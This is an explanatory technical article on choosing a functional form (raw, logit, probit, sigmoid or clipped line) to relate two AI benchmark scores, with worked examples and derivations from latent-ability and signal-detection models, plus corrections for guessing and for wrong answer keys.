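# Choosing the curve that relates two AI evaluation scores

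## What a curve through paired benchmark scores claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. It usually yields one number per model, the share of tasks the model got right. Researchers run prominent models on dozens of benchmarks, so they can also compare the benchmarks with each other. To compare two benchmarks, A and B, they can plot each model that has been run on both as a point on a graph, with its score on A on the horizontal axis and its score on B on the vertical axis. These two scores are the model's paired scores. For example, a model that scores 60% on A and 40% on B appears at (60, 40). With a few dozen models on the graph, the points often form a band that rises from lower left to upper right, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other.

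A curve fitted through that band gives a mapping, a rule that turns a score on A into an expected score on B. To fit one, the analyst first picks a functional form, which is a family of curves such as straight lines or S-shaped curves, and then finds the member of that family that passes closest to the points. The vertical distance from a model's point to the curve is its residual, which is positive when the model scores higher on B than the curve predicts.

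A pair of scores also depends on how the tests were run. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the joint product of the model, test version, prompting, computing budget, scoring procedure and date. If any factor other than the model changes between runs, the point can move even though the model is the same.

### What the plots are for

The most practical use of such a curve is to predict a score that nobody has measured. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered fewer than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Running the remaining tests takes money and days, so they built BenchPress, which estimates a model's missing scores from the ones it has. BenchPress uses many benchmarks at once, but they still had to choose a scale on which scores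 from different tests line up, as anyone plotting one benchmark against another must.

A second use is to detect contamination, which usually means that a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data and raised its score without a matching gain in ability. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) instead defines contamination by its effect. A model counts as contaminated if it does better on the suspect benchmark than expected from its score on a similar reference benchmark, given how other models do on both. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, and the curve through the other models predicts 37% on the suspect one. The model actually scores 72%, and the residual of 35 points is the estimated size of the contamination. A different curve through the same models would have given a different prediction.

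Researchers can also compare scores without fitting a curve. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a new test to match the difficulty of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They compared models' scores on the two tests with the 45-degree diagonal, which they called the "line of no overfit". The diagonal is also a mapping between scores, and a strict one, because it assumes that an uncontaminated model of any strength would score the same on both tests.

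If every model on the plot has gained about equally from leaked questions, the gain becomes part of the fitted curve and doesn't show up in the residuals. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) separates this uniform component of contamination, which shifts absolute scores, from a differential component, which changes the ranking.

Researchers also use the slope of these plots to check whether progress on an old test carries over to a new one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, and plotted each model's accuracy on the old images against its accuracy on the new ones. Researchers had tuned their models against the old images for almost ten years. If the tuning had only made models better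 on those particular images, the latest models would have gained on the old test and hardly at all on the new one, and the points would level off towards the right. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced the term effective robustness for residuals in plots of this kind, meaning accuracy on the altered test beyond what a baseline curve predicts from accuracy on the standard one.

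### Three scales for the same score

The raw scale leaves scores as percentages or fractions correct. Write $p$ for the fraction correct. The odds of a correct answer are $p/(1-p)$, so a model that gets 90% right has odds of 9 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of those odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The probit of $p$ is the value with a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) below it. It is written $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function.

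| Score | Odds of a correct answer | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 | −2.33 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 | −1.28 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 2.33 |

On the raw scale, the step from 50% to 90% is more than four times as long as the step from 90% to 99%. The second step is slightly longer than the first in logits (2.40 against 2.20) and slightly shorter in probits (1.04 against 1.28). Both transformations stretch the ends of the range relative to the middle, and the logit stretches them more. Neither is finite at exactly 0% or 100%.

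### What each form commits the analyst to

Costa writes the straight-line mappings as a single equation, here with A as the old test and B as the new one:

$$g(B) = \alpha + \beta\, g(A) + \varepsilon$$

The function $g$ is the chosen scale and $\varepsilon$ is the error. A slope $\beta$ of 1 means that, apart from error, B differs from A by a constant on that scale. The same points can have a slope of 1 on one scale and a very different slope on another, so a reported slope means little unless the reader knows $g$.

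On the raw scale the equation is a straight line, so a one-point gain on A always corresponds to $\beta$ points on B, whether a model climbs from 10% to 11% or from 94% to 95%. Recht and colleagues interpret raw slopes this way, taking a slope above 1 to mean that each percentage point gained on the old test brings more than a point on the new one. However, the formula doesn't keep predictions between 0 and 100%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), who plot their models on probit axes in *Accuracy on the Line*, point out that a bounded quantity can follow a straight line only over a limited range.

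A straight line on logit axes is a statement about odds. Undoing the logarithms gives

$$\text{odds}_B = e^{\alpha} \cdot \text{odds}_A^{\,\beta}$$

With a slope of 1, the odds on B are a fixed multiple of the odds on A, so doubling the odds on A doubles the odds on B, for weak and strong models alike. With a slope of 2, doubling the odds on A quadruples the odds on B. Predictions always stay between 0 and 100%. The line becomes a curve when converted back to percentages. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) shows one such fit as a straight line on logit axes and as a curve on raw axes.

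A probit line works the same way, but it measures gains in standard deviations of a bell curve. A gain of one standard deviation on A predicts a gain of $\beta$ standard deviations on B. The difference from the logit matters mostly at the extremes. Suppose a model scores 90% on A and 50% on B, its successor scores 99% on A, and the slope is 1. The odds on A have grown elevenfold, so a logit line predicts that the successor will score 92% on B. A probit line predicts 85%, and a raw line predicts 59%.

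A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that flattens at a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$:

$$B = L + (U - L)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bA)}}$$

A one-point gain on A raises the predicted B score most when B is halfway between its limits, and less and less towards either end. The logit line uses the same S-shaped function but treats both tests as bounded. The sigmoid above leaves A untransformed and bounds only B, which suits a horizontal axis with no natural upper end. That axis is often something other than a test score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use the logarithm of training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that they assume drives a model's scores on all the tests. An assumed curve from latent ability to expected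 score is called a link function, and the link functions of two tests together determine the shape of the mapping between them.

The clipped line is the angular relative of the sigmoid, a straight line cut off flat at both limits:

$$B = \min\bigl(U,\ \max(L,\ a + bA)\bigr)$$

Between the corners, each additional point on A corresponds to a fixed number of points on B. Beyond them, further gains on A correspond to no change on B. Ho and colleagues start from this shape, assuming that scores are roughly linear in ability unless the test is far too hard or far too easy. They adopt the sigmoid because they expect the transitions to be smooth.

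### Two models and three predictions

A simple example shows how much the choice of curve can matter. Suppose one older model scored 20% on A and 10% on B, and another scored 60% on A and 40% on B. The raw line through these two points has a slope of 0.75. The logit line has a slope of exactly 1, because both models' odds on B are four ninths of their odds on A. Between the two points, the lines barely differ. At 40% on A, the raw line gives 25% on B and the logit line gives 23%.

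If a new model scores 90% on A, the raw line predicts 62.5% on B, the probit line 76%, and the logit line 80%. If the model then scores 80% on B, an analyst using the raw line has a residual of 17.5 points to explain, and may suspect contamination or decide that newer models differ in kind from older ones, while an analyst using the logit line has no residual. For a model that scores 5% on A, the raw line predicts an impossible −1.25% on B, and the logit line predicts 2.3%.

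The conclusion about whether progress on A carries over to B depends just as much on the choice of curve. On raw axes, the slope of this example's logit line rises from 0.44 points of B per point of A at the far left to 2.25 at the far right, and it equals 1 at 60% on A. Somebody who fits a straight line to the raw scores will find a slope below 1 if they use only weak models and above 1 if they use only strong ones. They would report that gains on A shrink on the way to B in the first case and grow in the second, even though the ratio between the odds on the two benchmarks is constant throughout.

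### Where the scores run out

Scores often can't span the full range from 0 to 100% that the example assumed. The chance score is the score expected from random guessing. For a multiple-choice test, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes it to be 1 divided by the number of answer options, which is 25% with four options. A curve whose lower limit is zero then needs an adjustment for guessing. The reachable maximum is the highest score a perfect model could get, which is below 100% when some answers in the key are wrong.

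A benchmark has a floor or ceiling effect when models of different ability bunch together at its lowest or highest scores. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which was far more capable than the first GPT, though both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Their example of a ceiling is WinoGrande, an old test of common sense on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score very highly. On a plot with benchmark A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical, a floor on B puts the weak models along the bottom edge, and a ceiling on A puts the strong ones in a column at the right. If A is easy and B is hard, the band of points can become a hook, flat at first and then steep. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) illustrates the cause with two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME. Each has its own rising curve on a shared scale of ability, and both curves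 flatten near zero and one.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores bunch together near the highest reachable score, or ceiling. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define this by two conditions: the top models (five by default) differ by no more than the noise in their scores, and those scores are close to the ceiling. They estimate the ceiling from the best score so far, because few benchmarks have a trustworthy figure for it. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. The leading models then score about the same but may be well below the ceiling, and a later kind of model may spread the scores out again. A benchmark on which models have reached human level is still unsaturated if the models above that level differ measurably.

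### A curve that stays put

A stable mapping is one whose curve stays the same for later models, other developers or other training methods. Prediction needs this most obviously, because the model with the missing score is usually newer than the models behind the curve. Contamination tests need it as well, and the regression that Zhang, Jin and colleagues use on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems published in February 2025, makes the dependence visible. They predict the logit of a model's AIME score from the logit of its MATH-500 score and add a constant, $\gamma$, for models released after the AIME problems came out:

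$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{AIME}) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(\text{MATH-500}) + \gamma \cdot \text{released after AIME} + \varepsilon$$

A positive $\gamma$ means that the later models' odds on AIME are $e^{\gamma}$ times what the curve predicts from their MATH-500 scores. Leaked questions would produce this, and so would a new training method that helps more with AIME problems than with MATH-500 problems. A wrong functional form can also produce it. Later models are mostly stronger, so they sit further along the curve, and if the assumed form has the wrong bend there, they will all fall on the same side of it.

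## Working out what shape to expect

Since a wrong functional form can pass for a change in the models, it helps to have a reason for the form before looking at the points. A latent ability can supply one. Suppose that both tests depend on the same ability $\theta$, through link functions $F_A$ and $F_B$ that rise with it. Each score on A then corresponds to exactly one ability, $\theta = F_A^{-1}(A)$. Putting that ability into the other link function gives the mapping:

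$$B = F_B\bigl(F_A^{-1}(A)\bigr)$$

Ability no longer appears in the mapping between the two scores. If someone measured ability in other units, or stretched its scale unevenly, both link functions would change to match and the mapping would stay the same. The mapping's shape depends only on how the two link functions differ, so a plot of paired scores can't reveal either function separately.

### From questions to link functions

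A test's link function depends on how hard its questions are and how much their difficulty varies. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write a score as the model's chance of success averaged over the difficulties of all the questions. The link function is steep if the questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then lets a model solve many more of them, and gentle if they range from very easy to very hard.

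Recht and colleagues worked this out for normal distributions. They place each question's difficulty $\tau$ on the same scale as ability and set the chance of a correct answer to $\Phi(\theta - \tau)$. In other words, a model succeeds when its ability exceeds the question's difficulty plus some random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then difficulty plus noise is also normal, with mean $\mu$ and spread $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}$. The expected score is the share of that distribution below the model's ability:

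$$F(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta - \mu}{s}\right)$$

Taking the probit of the A score and solving for ability gives $\theta = \mu_A + s_A\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$. Substituting this into the formula for B gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(B) = \frac{s_A}{s_B}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) + \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{s_B}$$

This is a straight line on probit axes. The slope is A's spread divided by B's, and the intercept is the gap in average difficulty divided by B's spread. A slope below 1 can therefore arise because B's questions vary more in difficulty, even if progress on A carries over fully to B. If the two tests have the same average difficulty and B has twice the spread, a model that improves from 50% to 84% on A improves from 50% to 69% on B.

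The logistic case starts from the equation that Ho and colleagues fit to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%), and $\alpha$ is the steepness of the link function, which is larger when the tasks are closer together in difficulty. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the intercept of the straight-line equation in the previous section. The logit of the score is $\alpha(C - D)$, so $C = D_A + \operatorname{logit}(A)/\alpha_A$, and substitution gives

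$$\operatorname{logit}(B) = \frac{\alpha_B}{\alpha_A}\operatorname{logit}(A) + \alpha_B(D_A - D_B)$$

In the earlier example of two models whose odds on B were four ninths of their odds on A, the two tests are equally steep and $\alpha(D_B - D_A)$ is $\log(9/4)$, or 0.81.

Similarly, if both link functions are clipped lines, the mapping is straight on the raw scale as long as neither score has reached a limit.

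| Both link functions are | The mapping is straight on | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| normal curves | probit axes | $s_A/s_B$ |
| logistic curves | logit axes | $\alpha_B/\alpha_A$ |
| clipped lines | raw axes, between the limits | $\alpha_B/\alpha_A$ |

If two link functions have the same shape and differ only by a shift and a stretch, transforming both scores with the inverse of that shape gives a straight line. So choosing between raw, logit and probit axes also means guessing the shape of the link functions. Data on many benchmarks don't easily settle which shape is right. Ho and colleagues fitted a sigmoid and a clipped line to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The sigmoid accounted for 86.4% of the variance and the clipped line for 86.8%, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation.

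A mapping calculated in advance for a new benchmark B from published estimates of $\alpha$ and $D$ will probably predict scores on B that are too low. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Overestimating $D_B$ makes the intercept too low, which lowers the predicted scores.

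### Equal spreads, with B one unit harder

If tests A and B fit the normal case with equal spreads, and B is harder by one spread, the probit line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1. In the table, ability is measured in spreads above A's average difficulty, and each slope is calculated from the row above.

| Ability | Score on A | Score on B | Raw slope | Probit slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
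| −1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | | |
| 0 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 2.5 | 1 |

The models differ only in ability, which rises by one unit per row, yet the raw slope grows sixfold. At low ability, a gain lets a model answer many more of A's questions correctly but few more of B's. At high ability, the model already answers nearly all of A's questions correctly.

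More generally, the raw slope at any ability is the density of B's questions at that ability divided by the density of A's. A question's position on the ability scale includes the noise. In this example, the ratio is $e^{z - 1/2}$ for a model whose ability is $z$ spreads above A's average difficulty, so the slope is 0.61 for a model that scores 50% on A and 4.5 for one that scores 97.7%.

On logit axes, the slopes for the same rows are 1.25, 1.00 and 0.80, so the relationship bends gently the other way. A logit line through the two middle points predicts that the strongest model will score 89% on B, but it scores 84%.

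### What breaks the derivation

The derivation gives a straight line only if the two difficulty distributions have the same shape. Suppose the difficulties of A's questions are normally distributed with a spread of 1, while half of B's questions are easy and half are hard. The difficulties in each half of B are also normally distributed with a spread of 1, but the easy half is centred two units below A's average difficulty and the hard half two units above it.

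| Score on A | Score on B | Probit slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 25.0% | |
| 15.9% | 42.1% | 0.48 |
| 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.20 |
| 84.1% | 57.9% | 0.20 |
| 97.7% | 75.0% | 0.48 |

As models rise from 16% to 84% on A, they gain only 16 points on B, because they have already solved most of the easy group and are still too weak for most of the hard one. Somebody who saw only the first three models might conclude that progress on A had stopped carrying over to B. But each model improves on the last by the same amount, and the curve steepens again once models can solve more of the hard group. No straight line on raw, logit or probit axes fits this curve.

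Real benchmarks differ in how their questions are spread across difficulty levels. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks, rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark to run from 0 to 1, and measured how far the questions would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. The distance was 0.164 for MATH-500 and 0.064 for OlympiadBench, another mathematics test. They also looked for gaps in difficulty between neighbouring problems. In AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each, the five widest gaps take up about half of each test's range. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has a single gap covering 16.5% of the range.

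Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a band of difficulty no wider than the largest gap can leave the score unchanged. This worst case requires a model to improve only on questions of one difficulty. In the item model they use to estimate difficulties, any rise in ability raises the chance of success on every question, so the link function rises more slowly across a gap but still rises. A few wide gaps are therefore more likely to cause gentle waves in a mapping than flat steps.

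The difficulties of the images in ImageNet, the source of the best-known straight lines, could form either two humps or one broad bell. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) ran eleven very different image classifiers on its validation set. Allowing for one exception per image, all the models were right on 46.0% of the images and all were wrong on 11.5%, so the differences between them came mainly from the other 42.5%. Success rates can pile up at both ends like this even when the difficulties form a single bell. In Recht and colleagues' model, a classifier whose ability equals the average difficulty has success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 across images if $\sigma$ is 1, and piled up at 0 and 1 if $\sigma$ is larger. Meding and colleagues' counts fit one broad bell as well as they fit two humps.

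The derivation also fails if the tests draw on more than one ability. Two models can then reach the same score on A with different strengths and get different scores on B, so B is no longer a function of A. The fitted curve describes an average, which has a shallower slope. Suppose A and B measure different abilities, and across models the two abilities are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$. The slope of the average probit line is then $\rho\, s_A/s_B$. Predicting A from B also gives a different line from predicting B from A, whereas with a single ability the two lines are the same.

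*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between the abilities estimated from ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of school science questions, and 0.80 between those estimated from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.80 would make the AIME slope a fifth shallower than the ratio of spreads. Part of this shortfall may be noise, since the paper attributes the weaker correlations in this group of tests to the small scale of the experiment.

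### Two explanations of the image-classifier lines

Recht and colleagues developed their Gaussian model as a possible explanation for their plots. Their ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original images. All of them did worse on the new images, but the points lay close to a line, and closer on probit axes than on raw ones. In the Gaussian model, if the new images are harder on average, every classifier loses accuracy, but the classifiers keep their order and their probits stay on a line.

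One of their experiments fits this account. They built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of candidate photographs. The versions differed in how often crowd workers had picked an image as a match for its label. When that rate averaged 73%, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher. All three plots were close to straight, so changing the average difficulty moved the line without scattering the points, as the model predicts. The experiment doesn't test whether the difficulties are normally distributed, and Recht and colleagues say that their model "should not be seen as the true explanation". They chose the normal curve because it makes the calculation simple.

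*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives approximately straight lines from two assumptions, without using any notion of ability or difficulty. Both assumptions can be checked against the models' answers.

The first assumption is that better models get right nearly everything that worse models get right. For any two models, Mania and Sra define the dominance probability as the share of images that the less accurate model classifies correctly and the more accurate one gets wrong. They assume that it never exceeds a small number $\zeta$. If it is zero for every pair, the models are ordered. Among 66 ImageNet models, every dominance probability was below 0.09 and 76% were below 0.05.

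The other assumption is that the two data distributions are close, in a sense that depends on the models. Any three models divide the images into eight groups, according to which of the three are right. Mania and Sra ignore the groups that all three get right or all three get wrong, because a change in those moves all three points up or down together. For each of the other six, let $p$ be the group's share of the old distribution and $q$ its share of the new one. They require

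$$(1 - \delta_1)\,p - \nu_1 \;\le\; q \;\le\; (1 + \delta_2)\,p + \nu_2$$

For ImageNet and its new test set, Mania and Sra found that the condition held for all 274,560 groups with $\delta_1 = 0.31$, $\delta_2 = 0.38$, and extra margins of 0.5 percentage points below ($\nu_1$) and 0.8 above ($\nu_2$). Apart from those margins, no group shrank by more than 31% or grew by more than 38%.

To see why the two assumptions together keep the points near a line, take three ordered models with accuracies $a_1 \le a_2 \le a_3$ on the old images. The second model's gain over the first is exactly the group of images that models 2 and 3 get right and model 1 gets wrong. The third model's further gain is the group that only model 3 gets right. Suppose for simplicity that the models are ordered on the new images too. The slope of each step is then $q/p$ for the group concerned. Closeness keeps both ratios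 between about $1 - \delta_1$ and $1 + \delta_2$, so the path can't bend sharply at the middle model. With $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set to zero, the middle model's residual $r$ from the line through the other two satisfies

$$r \;\le\; \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2}\cdot\frac{2(a_3 - a_2)(a_2 - a_1)}{a_3 - a_1}$$

Otherwise the bound grows by at most three times the larger of $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. For example, if both $\delta$s are 0.2 and the outer models score 40% and 80% on the old test, a model that scores 60% must lie within 4 points of the line.

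For a whole set of ordered models, Mania and Sra show that some line has residuals no larger than

$$\frac{25}{64}\,(a_{\max} - a_{\min})\,\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2} + 3\max(\nu_1, \nu_2)$$

With the ImageNet constants and accuracies from 21% to 83%, the guarantee comes to 10.8 points. This is loose, since the largest actual residual from the raw line was 4.4 points. Real models are also only approximately ordered. For three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and $\zeta = 0.05$, Mania and Sra calculated numerically that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three.

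Two counterexamples, again with old accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, show that neither assumption is enough alone. In the first, the models are perfectly ordered on both tests, but the distributions are far apart. The images that separate the first model from the second make up 10% of the old test and 40% of the new one, and the images that only the third model gets right are absent from the new test. The new accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. In the second, the distributions are as close as those of ImageNet and its new test set, but the models make their mistakes independently on the old test, so dominance probabilities reach 0.18. The new accuracies can then be 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points below the line. If the models had been ordered, the gap could have been at most 5.5 points.

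The two explanations overlap, despite their different starting points. If models are perfectly ordered, each image has a place in the ranking above which every model gets it right, and that place works like a difficulty on a scale of ability. Mania and Sra make no assumption about how those difficulties are distributed. The ratio $q/p$ is also the ratio of question densities that set the raw slope in the example above, taken over a step instead of at a point. In their counterexample with ordered models, the two difficulty distributions have different shapes.

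The two explanations differ when one test is much harder than the other. Recht and colleagues' model predicts a straight probit line however much harder B is, whereas Mania and Sra's bound loosens as the densities become less alike. In the example with B one unit harder, the step from 84.1% to 97.7% on A corresponds to two and a half times as many points on B, so $\delta_2$ has to be about 1.5. For ordered models at 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% on A, the bound then allows a residual of 15 points, and the middle model lies 15 points below the raw line through the other two. Mania and Sra's theory therefore supports a straight raw line between two versions of the same test, but gives little reason to expect one between an easy benchmark and a hard one.

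The theory allows a gentle bend, and when Mania and Sra used constants that cover 95% of the groups, the lower edge of the permitted region nearly matched the probit curve. A line with one bend on raw axes also fitted the ImageNet points almost as well as the probit line. Mania and Sra conclude that the good probit fit may be a coincidence. They don't know why image classifiers are so similar, but suggest training data and model design as possible causes.

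For language models, how well the ordering holds depends on the benchmark. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) took three sets of six models and ranked the models in each set by overall benchmark score. They collected 20 answers from each model to each question and flagged questions where stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance should allow. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they flagged 4% to 8% of the questions, which is hardly more than their 5% threshold could produce by chance. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, they flagged 48% to 58%. On GSM8K, they flagged 4% for models from the Qwen2.5 family and 28% for a mixture of families. These figures count reversals but don't measure their size, so they can't be used directly in Mania and Sra's bound. Still, they give less reason to expect a tight curve for GPQA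 than for MATH, and less for models from different developers than for models within a family.

### Straight lines in signal detection

Psychologists and radiologists found the same pattern decades earlier. Suppose a radiologist reports a lesion whenever a scan's impression of abnormality exceeds some criterion. A more lenient criterion produces more hits (lesions correctly reported) but also more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion varies. It has the same structure as a mapping between two tests. The criterion corresponds to ability, because it is a single hidden number that determines both rates, and the distributions of impressions from healthy and diseased patients correspond to the two difficulty distributions. If both distributions of impressions are normal, the ROC is a straight line on probit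 axes, and its slope is the ratio of their standard deviations.

*Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) collected ROCs from experiments on seeing flashes of light, remembering words and smells, and training pigeons, and from practical fields such as brain scanning, weather forecasting and lie detection. Straight probit lines fitted them well, nearly always with slopes between 0.5 and 1.5. Stretching the hidden scale changes both distributions but leaves the ROC unchanged, for the same reason that ability dropped out of the mapping. A straight probit line therefore means only that some stretching of the scale would make both distributions normal at once, and Swets didn't infer that the underlying impressions were themselves normal.

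That condition is easy to satisfy, at least approximately. In *The Robustness of the "Binormal" Assumptions Used in Fitting ROC Curves*, Hanley (1988) argued that even if the true distributions were of another type, such as Poisson or gamma, the straight probit line would differ too little from the true curve to matter in practice, and that random variation between cases would usually hide the difference. In *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis*, Hanley (1996) chose pairs of distributions without regard to normality and changed the scale so that one member of each pair became normal. The other member then looked close to normal too.

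Exponential distributions, which have a peak at one end and a single long tail, show how far this tolerance goes. One pair of them gives a hit rate equal to the fourth root of the false-alarm rate. On probit axes, a straight line through the points at false-alarm rates of 1% and 90% stays within 3 percentage points of the true curve between them, so with ordinary amounts of noise nobody would reject the straight line.

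The tolerance is much smaller outside the range of the data. A probit line through the points at 50% and 90% predicts a hit rate of 24% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the true hit rate is 32%. *Limitations to the Robustness of Binormal ROC Curves* (Walsh, 1997) examines the related problem of how a wrong model and the location of the decision thresholds affect the results. Similarly, if the benchmark scores of mid-range models fall on a straight probit line, that is weak evidence that the difficulties are normally distributed, and it doesn't establish that much weaker or stronger models will fall on the same line.

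## Correcting for guessing and for unreachable top marks

The link functions in the previous section cover scores from 0 to 100%, but many tests have a chance score $c$ above zero and a reachable maximum $u$ below 100%. On such a test, an uncorrected logit or probit stretches the scale near 0 and 100% when it should stretch it near $c$ and $u$.

Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest blindly, and a share $u$ of the answer keys are right. If the wrong keys are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, the answers it knows earn $uk$. Its guesses match the key at the chance rate whether or not the key is right, which adds $c(1-k)$. The expected score is

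$$p = uk + c(1-k) = c + (u-c)\,k$$

Solving for $k$ gives the rescaled score, and its logit follows:

$$k = \frac{p-c}{u-c}, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(k) = \log\frac{p-c}{u-p}$$

An analyst can rescale both scores this way and fit a straight line to the logits. Equivalently, they can leave the B scores as percentages and fit the curve

$$B = c_B + (u_B - c_B)\,\sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta \log\frac{A-c_A}{u_A-A}\right)$$

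where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the standard sigmoid. For a probit line, $\Phi$ takes the place of $\sigma$ and the probit of the rescaled A score takes the place of the logarithm.

Psychophysicists, who study how people detect faint lights and sounds, have long used the same curve. They call the lower limit the guess rate and the gap between the upper limit and 100% the lapse rate, meaning the share of trials on which the observer blinks or presses the wrong button. Lapses are the observer's own mistakes, whereas errors in a test's answer key lower the maximum score for every model. AI models have lapses too, mostly in how they format their answers.

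### Guessing bends a straight line

Suppose A is a test with four options per question, B asks for free responses, and neither answer key has errors. Each of five models can answer the same share of questions without guessing on A as on B, so the true relation between corrected logits is a straight line with a slope of 1. The table shows the effect of not correcting A for guessing. Each slope is calculated between its row and the row above.

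| Share known (= score on B) | Score on A | Uncorrected logit of A | Logit of B | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.75% | −0.91 | −2.94 | |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | −1.39 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.51 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 85% | 1.73 | 1.39 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 96.25% | 3.25 | 2.94 | 1.03 |

The slope at any point is $A/k$, which is $0.75 + 0.25/k$ here. It grows without limit as $k$ approaches zero and is close to 1 for strong models, which rarely need to guess. An uncorrected line fitted to the two weakest models would predict a score of 81% on B for the middle model, which scores 50%. If the multiple-choice test is on the vertical axis instead, the slopes become their reciprocals and rise from 0.32 to 0.97, so the gains of weak models seem to hardly carry over.

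The problem remains when both tests are multiple-choice, unless each model knows the same share of the answers on both. If A and B both have four options, and the true odds on B are four ninths of those on A, as in the first section's example, the uncorrected slope rises from 0.55 to 0.96 over the same range of A.

### Wrong keys bend it at the other end

Suppose 5% of the answers in a free-response test's answer key are wrong, so the maximum score is effectively 95%. A score of 94% has a logit of 2.75 with a maximum of 100%, but 4.54 with a maximum of 95%. A model that improves from 90% to 94% gains 0.55 logits without the correction and 1.65 with it, so ignoring the wrong answers in the key hides two thirds of the gain.

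If B has these wrong keys and A has none, the uncorrected slope drops as the models improve. For models that know the same share of both tests, the slope is 0.95 when that share is 50%, 0.51 when it is 95%, and 0.17 when it is 99%. An analyst could easily conclude that the relationship between the tests no longer held for the newest models.

The correction is very sensitive to the maximum, $u$, when scores are close to it. Raising $u$ from 95% to 96% lowers the logit of a 94% score from 4.54 to 3.85. If $u$ is set at 94%, the logit is infinite, and below that it is undefined. So a small error in $u$ can matter more for the strongest models than the choice between logit and probit.

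### Taking the chance score from the format

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis, follows the usual rule of setting the chance score $c$ to one divided by the number of options. It does this for 19 reasoning tasks with 2 to 19 options, so $c$ ranges from 50% down to 5%. The thesis leaves the upper limit at 100%, which gives the logit $\log\frac{p-c}{1-p}$. It contrasts this with a curve that Owen (2024) used to predict scores from model size, which shifts a whole sigmoid up by $c$ plus a fitted offset. That curve is always 100 points tall, so it can't both start at 25% and level off at 100% on a four-option test.

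The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models with downloadable weights, also rescales scores. A score of 60% on four-option GPQA becomes 46.7%, according to Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* illustrates the reason for rescaling with two models. One scores 0 on a free-response test and 52 on a two-option test, and the other scores 10 and 40. The first has the higher raw average, 26 against 25, but both two-option scores are about what random answers earn. After rescaling, with scores below chance set to zero, the averages are 2 and 5, and the second model is ahead.

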